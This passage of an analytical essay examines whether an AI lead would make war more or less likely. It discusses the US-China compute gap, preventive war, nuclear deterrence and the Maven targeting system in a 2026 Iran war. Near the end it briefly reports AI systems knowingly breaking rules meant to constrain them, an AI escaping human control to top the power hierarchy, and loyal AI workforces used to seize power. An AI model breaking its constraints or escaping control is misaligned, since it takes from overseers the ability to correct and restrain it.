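China's ability to strike American cities, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945–49, favors peace. Unless AI has already removed that deterrent, an American attack to preserve a monopoly would be far more dangerous for Americans than the one von Neumann proposed would have been.

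According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom also argues that if the leader is itself an AI system, many of the things that discourage people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not restrain it. One of these is most people's unwillingness to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

### The American lead in 2026

China's AI models are close to American ones in quality, but China has far less computing power. In May 2026, Anthropic said the best American models were at least several months ahead, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Anthropic also cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The American supply also includes chips from Google and Amazon, which are making more of their own.

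Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and has campaigned for export controls, so it has an interest in how people see this gap. But executives at leading Chinese laboratories also complain of a shortage of chips. Chinese companies have stayed close partly through their own talent. Anthropic says they have also done so by evading export controls and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

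If armies continue to adopt AI advances at an ordinary pace, a lead of a few months is far too short to bring the kind of dominance the United States had in 1991, so China has little reason to risk a war over it. But Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could be decisive if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly. Neither government can be sure which will happen. The computing gap makes this uncertainty worse for China, because it gives Chinese leaders reason to expect to fall further behind.

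Power transition theorists think the danger is greatest when rivals are near parity, which seems to favor Anthropic's proposal for a large lead. However, the logic of preventive war suggests that the most dangerous time may be while the lead is growing, when the weaker side can still act but expects to lose that ability soon. A 24-month lead might be safer than a 3-month lead once everyone has accepted it, but the United States would first have to pass through the period in between. It could make that period less dangerous by leaving China's nuclear deterrent alone and saying so, although China would have to judge that promise by what American weapons could do.

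Experts disagree about whether to shorten the period of uncertainty. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long wait before AGI is the main source of miscalculation, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but a government that believes it is close to a decisive advantage has a strong reason to hide how close it is.

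A preventive attack could start with Taiwan rather than American data centers. The most advanced American AI chips come largely from factories there, and China claims the island as its own territory. A blockade would cut off much of the supply without an attack on the United States. China also has reasons to want Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, so fear of falling behind in AI could add to the danger in a dispute that already worries Keohane and others, even if no Chinese leader would risk war over AI alone.

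## What an established AI power would change about the causes of war

Suppose that one state gains a secure lead in AI and avoids the war that the race for it might cause. How peaceful the world would then be depends mainly on what the lead allows that state to do to others. There are three broad possibilities:

- Rivals keep nuclear deterrents that work. The leader is far richer and better armed than anyone else, but it cannot safely invade Russia or China. This is unipolarity, so both Wohlforth's and Monteiro's predictions apply.
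- AI defeats those deterrents. Other states keep their governments and armies, but today's major powers become as exposed to attack as minor ones.
- One actor controls the external behavior of all the others. Monteiro says his theory would then no longer apply, and the closest precedents are empires.

| Cause of war | Deterrents survive | AI defeats deterrents | One actor controls all |
|---|---|---|---|
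| Rivalry for leadership | Weak | Very weak, unless a rival can rearm | Becomes a struggle over who rules |
| Uncertainty about who would win | Low for a world war, higher for local ones | Low, if others can see the lead | Low until control slips |
| Commitment problems | Serious for minor powers | Serious for every other state | Nobody can enforce the ruler's promises |
| Leader's cost of fighting | Lower against minor powers | Lower against everyone | Lower still |
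| Leader's domestic restraints | Weaker if machines replace soldiers | Weaker still, because its own cities are safer | Depend on who commands the machines |

### If rivals keep their deterrents

A large AI lead would discourage a contest for leadership for the reasons Wohlforth gave in 1999, but it would do much less to help the leader get its way with nuclear-armed states. Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. The much larger American arsenal has not noticeably helped the United States change North Korea's behavior.

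Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calling nuclear deterrence a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on others.

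Nuclear deterrence would also limit an AI power's ability to prevent wars. If Russia still had a working nuclear deterrent, the AI power would have the same reason as the United States to keep its troops out of Ukraine, so its lead in AI would not by itself prevent another war of that kind.

Wohlforth's argument that a clear hierarchy prevents miscalculation also requires other states to see how far ahead the leader is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its computers, so both sides could expect to win.

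Fearon suggests a partial offset. A state that suspects hackers are in its own systems cannot be confident that any complex operation will work, so if both sides have this doubt, both should be slower to attack. A leader with secure systems would have much less doubt. It might have good reasons for confidence that its opponents could not see, and it could not easily show them, because revealing that it had broken into their systems would let them repair the breach.

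Most of the new danger would fall on states without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects AI to bring similar advantages against opponents that cannot threaten nuclear retaliation. He guesses that AI will favor defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground, but this would help little if a state's only possible supplier of advanced AI is the state threatening it.

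He also expects AI to make biological and chemical weapons easier for small groups to build. A laboratory is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, so a leading power that feared such weapons would have more weak states to suspect. Monteiro's argument about preventive war would cover more cases than it did after 1990.

### When war becomes cheaper for the leader

Suppose the leading state would certainly win a war over something worth 6 to it. If it would lose 10 in lives and money, it does better not to fight. If AI cuts those losses to 4, perhaps by replacing soldiers with machines, the state gains 2 overall by fighting.

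If a government lost fewer soldiers in war, voters would also restrain it less, because it could fight for longer before the public turned against the war.

But a weaker state that knows war would now do the leader little harm has good reason to concede. The leader would accept any deal that gave it more than 2, and the weaker state could keep the rest and avoid the destruction. As in Fearon's theory, when everyone knows that the leader has less to lose from war, the result is harsher terms for the weaker state rather than more fighting.

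However, the weaker state may not know how much the leader would lose in a war. Suppose the weaker state itself would lose 20, including the 6 in dispute. If the leader demands 3, the weaker state should give in if it thinks the chance that the leader would fight is above 15 percent. If the leader demands all 6, that threshold rises to 30 percent. A state that puts the chance at 20 percent will therefore accept the smaller demand and refuse the larger one. If the leader would in fact now lose little by fighting, refusal leads to war. The leader cannot resolve the uncertainty by announcing that its expected losses have fallen, because it would have reason to say so even if they hadn't.

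When war costs less, it also takes less overconfidence to make bargaining fail. In Fearon's $100 example, where war costs each side $20, bargaining fails only if the two sides' combined overconfidence exceeds 40 percentage points. If AI cuts the leader's cost to $5, the threshold falls to 25 points. If AI also raises the opponent's cost to $35, the threshold returns to 40. Whether AI makes this kind of war more likely therefore depends on whether it lowers the leader's cost by more than it raises the opponent's.

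### Whether better monitoring would help

AI might also make promises easier to check. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let states make binding commitments. Debs and Monteiro found that peace prevails when everyone can see whether a state is arming. In the earlier example, the unipole attacked when it thought the chance of a secret nuclear program was above 50 percent. If AI analysis of satellite images and trade records lowered the unipole's estimate from 60 to 10 percent, the unipole would no longer have a reason to attack.

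Monitoring can only help a government willing to act on the findings, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 while inspectors were finding no evidence of a weapons program. Monitoring is also one-sided, because it can show that a weak state has no weapons program but not what the leading state will demand next year. The same sensors would help the leading state find its opponent's air defenses.

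Promises about AI itself are harder to check than promises about nuclear weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Brundage is more hopeful, because a chip can do only so many calculations per second. Inspectors who knew where the advanced chips were could work out how much of its computing power a country had accounted for and press it to explain the rest. Such inspections would be most useful for reassuring weaker states about the leader, but the leader has the least need to allow them.

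### If AI defeats the deterrents

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI might do this. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a rival can add 100 missiles for $100 million and force the leader to spend $1 billion on interceptors. If AI does most of the design and engineering work and interceptors fall to $100,000 each, the same number would cost the leader only $10 million. The leader could also afford large satellite networks to look for submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of such equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s.

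The strike would be risky even with cheaper equipment. The attacker would have to find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos and prevent a launch on warning, all at about the same time. If each task had an independent 95 percent chance of complete success, there would be about a 19 percent chance that some weapons survived and missile defenses had to stop them. Some methods are also unreliable. For example, the lasers that might detect a submarine from space need clear weather. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that AI would help a defender find new ways to retaliate, although changing strategic systems takes a very long time and the effort could start an arms race.

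If the leader overcame these problems, it could protect states such as Ukraine without risking a nuclear attack on its own cities. This is the best argument that disarming rivals would reduce war. A Russian government that expected the leader to intervene, and knew it could not deter the leader with nuclear threats, would probably not have invaded in 2022. India and Pakistan might also be less willing to fight each other if an outside power could overwhelm either of them.

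Russia and China would be in the position Monteiro describes for minor powers, with no other state able to protect them. They would have strong reasons to rebuild a deterrent in secret, perhaps with hidden bombs or biological weapons, and the leader would have strong reasons to stop them. China would be a much more dangerous case than Iraq because its industry would let it rearm quickly and on a large scale. American allies would also have cause to worry, since Britain and France could no longer count on their own nuclear weapons if the leader's policy changed.

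Some of these advantages might also be temporary. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system would disable it only for a while, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. An advantage that lasts only a few days is much more dangerous than a lasting one, because the leader would lose it by waiting to negotiate.

The leader's own restraint might also weaken. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than tens of millions. He thinks governments have been willing to start wars that killed tens of thousands. But the leader might not need to fight at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a state with a "strategic monopoly" whose rivals are subject to its will, and Pimpale expects such a state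 to have enormous leverage in negotiations even if it never used a nuclear weapon.

History gives limited support to the hope that a state with this ability would hold back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly. Monteiro wrote in 2011, citing work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, that the United States had a chance of a successful disarming strike against Russia, and it did not try one. But American leaders could not be confident of escaping serious losses in either period, so these cases do not show that a state able to attack safely would hold back.

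### If one actor controls the others

An actor that controlled every state's external behavior could stop wars between states almost by definition. It could enforce bargains among them, and no state could build an army to challenge it. Monteiro cites an argument by Daniel Nexon and Thomas Wright that empires work differently from systems of independent states because the center keeps its subjects divided and no balance of power operates. A theory of how states balance against each other therefore explains little about empires.

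Empires have had plenty of violence other than wars between states. Rome kept many former enemies from fighting each other, but its generals fought for the throne, which changed hands repeatedly in AD 69, and provinces such as Judea revolted. The Taiping Rebellion against China's Qing dynasty, from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people by common estimates, roughly as many as the First World War. Lists of wars between states leave out such conflicts, so almost any empire would look peaceful if judged by those lists alone.

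Uncertainty and commitment problems cause revolts as well as wars. Subjects may misjudge how strong the government is or whether its army will stay loyal. Rebels may keep fighting even when they expect to lose, because once they disarm, nobody can hold the government to a promise of amnesty.

AI could make revolt much harder than it was under Rome or the Qing. Those governments relied on local officials and large numbers of soldiers, who could change sides, and news of a rebellion took days or weeks to reach the capital. A ruler with constant surveillance and automated weapons would depend less on anyone's loyalty. This could prevent civil wars, but it could also remove one of the few reasons for a ruler with no outside enemies to treat people well, so the government could kill a great many people even if there were very little war.

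The struggle to control the dominant power would matter more than any foreign quarrel. Fearon cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that a head of state, an officer or the leader of an AI project might build an AI workforce loyal only to them and use it to seize power. A democracy that gained control of the world might therefore not remain a democracy. Bostrom hopes that a single world authority could end arms races, but that depends on who would run it and whether anyone could remove them.

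### Maven and the war against Iran

The most prominent recent evidence on AI in war comes from the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and selecting targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

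Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In the example above, a government that expects losses of 4 from a war but suffers losses of 10 ends up 4 behind instead of 2 ahead. AI could therefore lead to more wars just by making the losses look small, even if they are not.

The war also suggests that AI has not removed domestic restraints. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections. Those losses came too late to prevent the attack, but they may affect whether the next government launches a similar one.

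On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but it still had not published them by late November.

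People disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. Officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that they blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site. It also reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September 2026 article in Outlook India.

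Petraeus and the officials could both be right. A person may have approved the strike without enough time or information to notice the mistake. Feldstein says that operators have very little time to review each target, so a human's final decision may provide much less protection than it seems to.

Little evidence supports the more optimistic claim that AI also makes war less deadly for civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. He describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander ordered an attack that killed two of the three men inside. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim.

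This evidence of how the United States fights tells us very little about whether AI makes war more likely. Maven helped choose targets after the government had decided to attack, and the government had other reasons for that decision, including Iran's nuclear program and recent military losses. The United States also fought its earlier wars against weak states without comparable AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy, so officials may well have expected AI to make the war easier. To show that this expectation mattered, researchers would need evidence that the government would not have attacked without it, and a single war is a poor basis for a general conclusion.

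### How far the comparison with American dominance holds

Supporters and critics of AI dominance both cite the American record since 1991, but an AI lead could differ from America's lead in ways that matter to each side.

A lead in AI might not last as long as the American lead, which rested on ships, bases and alliances that took decades to build. A spy could copy an AI model in far less time, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI lead short-lived. Fearon adds that turning good ideas into weapons still takes factories, training and thousands of practical decisions. If a lead in AI lasts one year and new weapons take five years to deploy, rivals may catch up before the leader becomes dominant.

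Supporters can answer that AI may shorten those five years, and that a stolen model is of limited use without enough computing power to run it. If they are right, the lead could last much longer than critics expect. But a leader that thinks its advantage is about to disappear has a reason to fight while it is still ahead, so a short lead could be more dangerous than a long one or none.

Who holds the lead also matters. Theories of unipolarity assume that the strongest actor is a state, but private companies build the best AI models. Brundage expects companies to keep doing so and to supply governments with most of their advanced systems. A company has no territory or nuclear weapons, and its government could probably force it to cooperate, so in practice the lead would belong largely to the state. Still, a company that refused to support a particular war might restrain its government, which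 arms factories have rarely done. A company that sold its systems widely would shrink its own country's lead.

The comparison fails if AI systems do not obey their owners. Wohlforth and Monteiro disagree about how a dominant government will use its power, but both assume that it controls its own forces. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, and warn that a superintelligent system that escaped human control might end up at the top of the hierarchy.

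A much smaller failure could also start a war. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs contributed to the sudden stock market crash of 2010. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that AI involvement in military decisions could make major wars more likely. A government that could not fully control its weapons would also find it harder to reassure others, because those weapons might attack even if it had sincerely promised not to.
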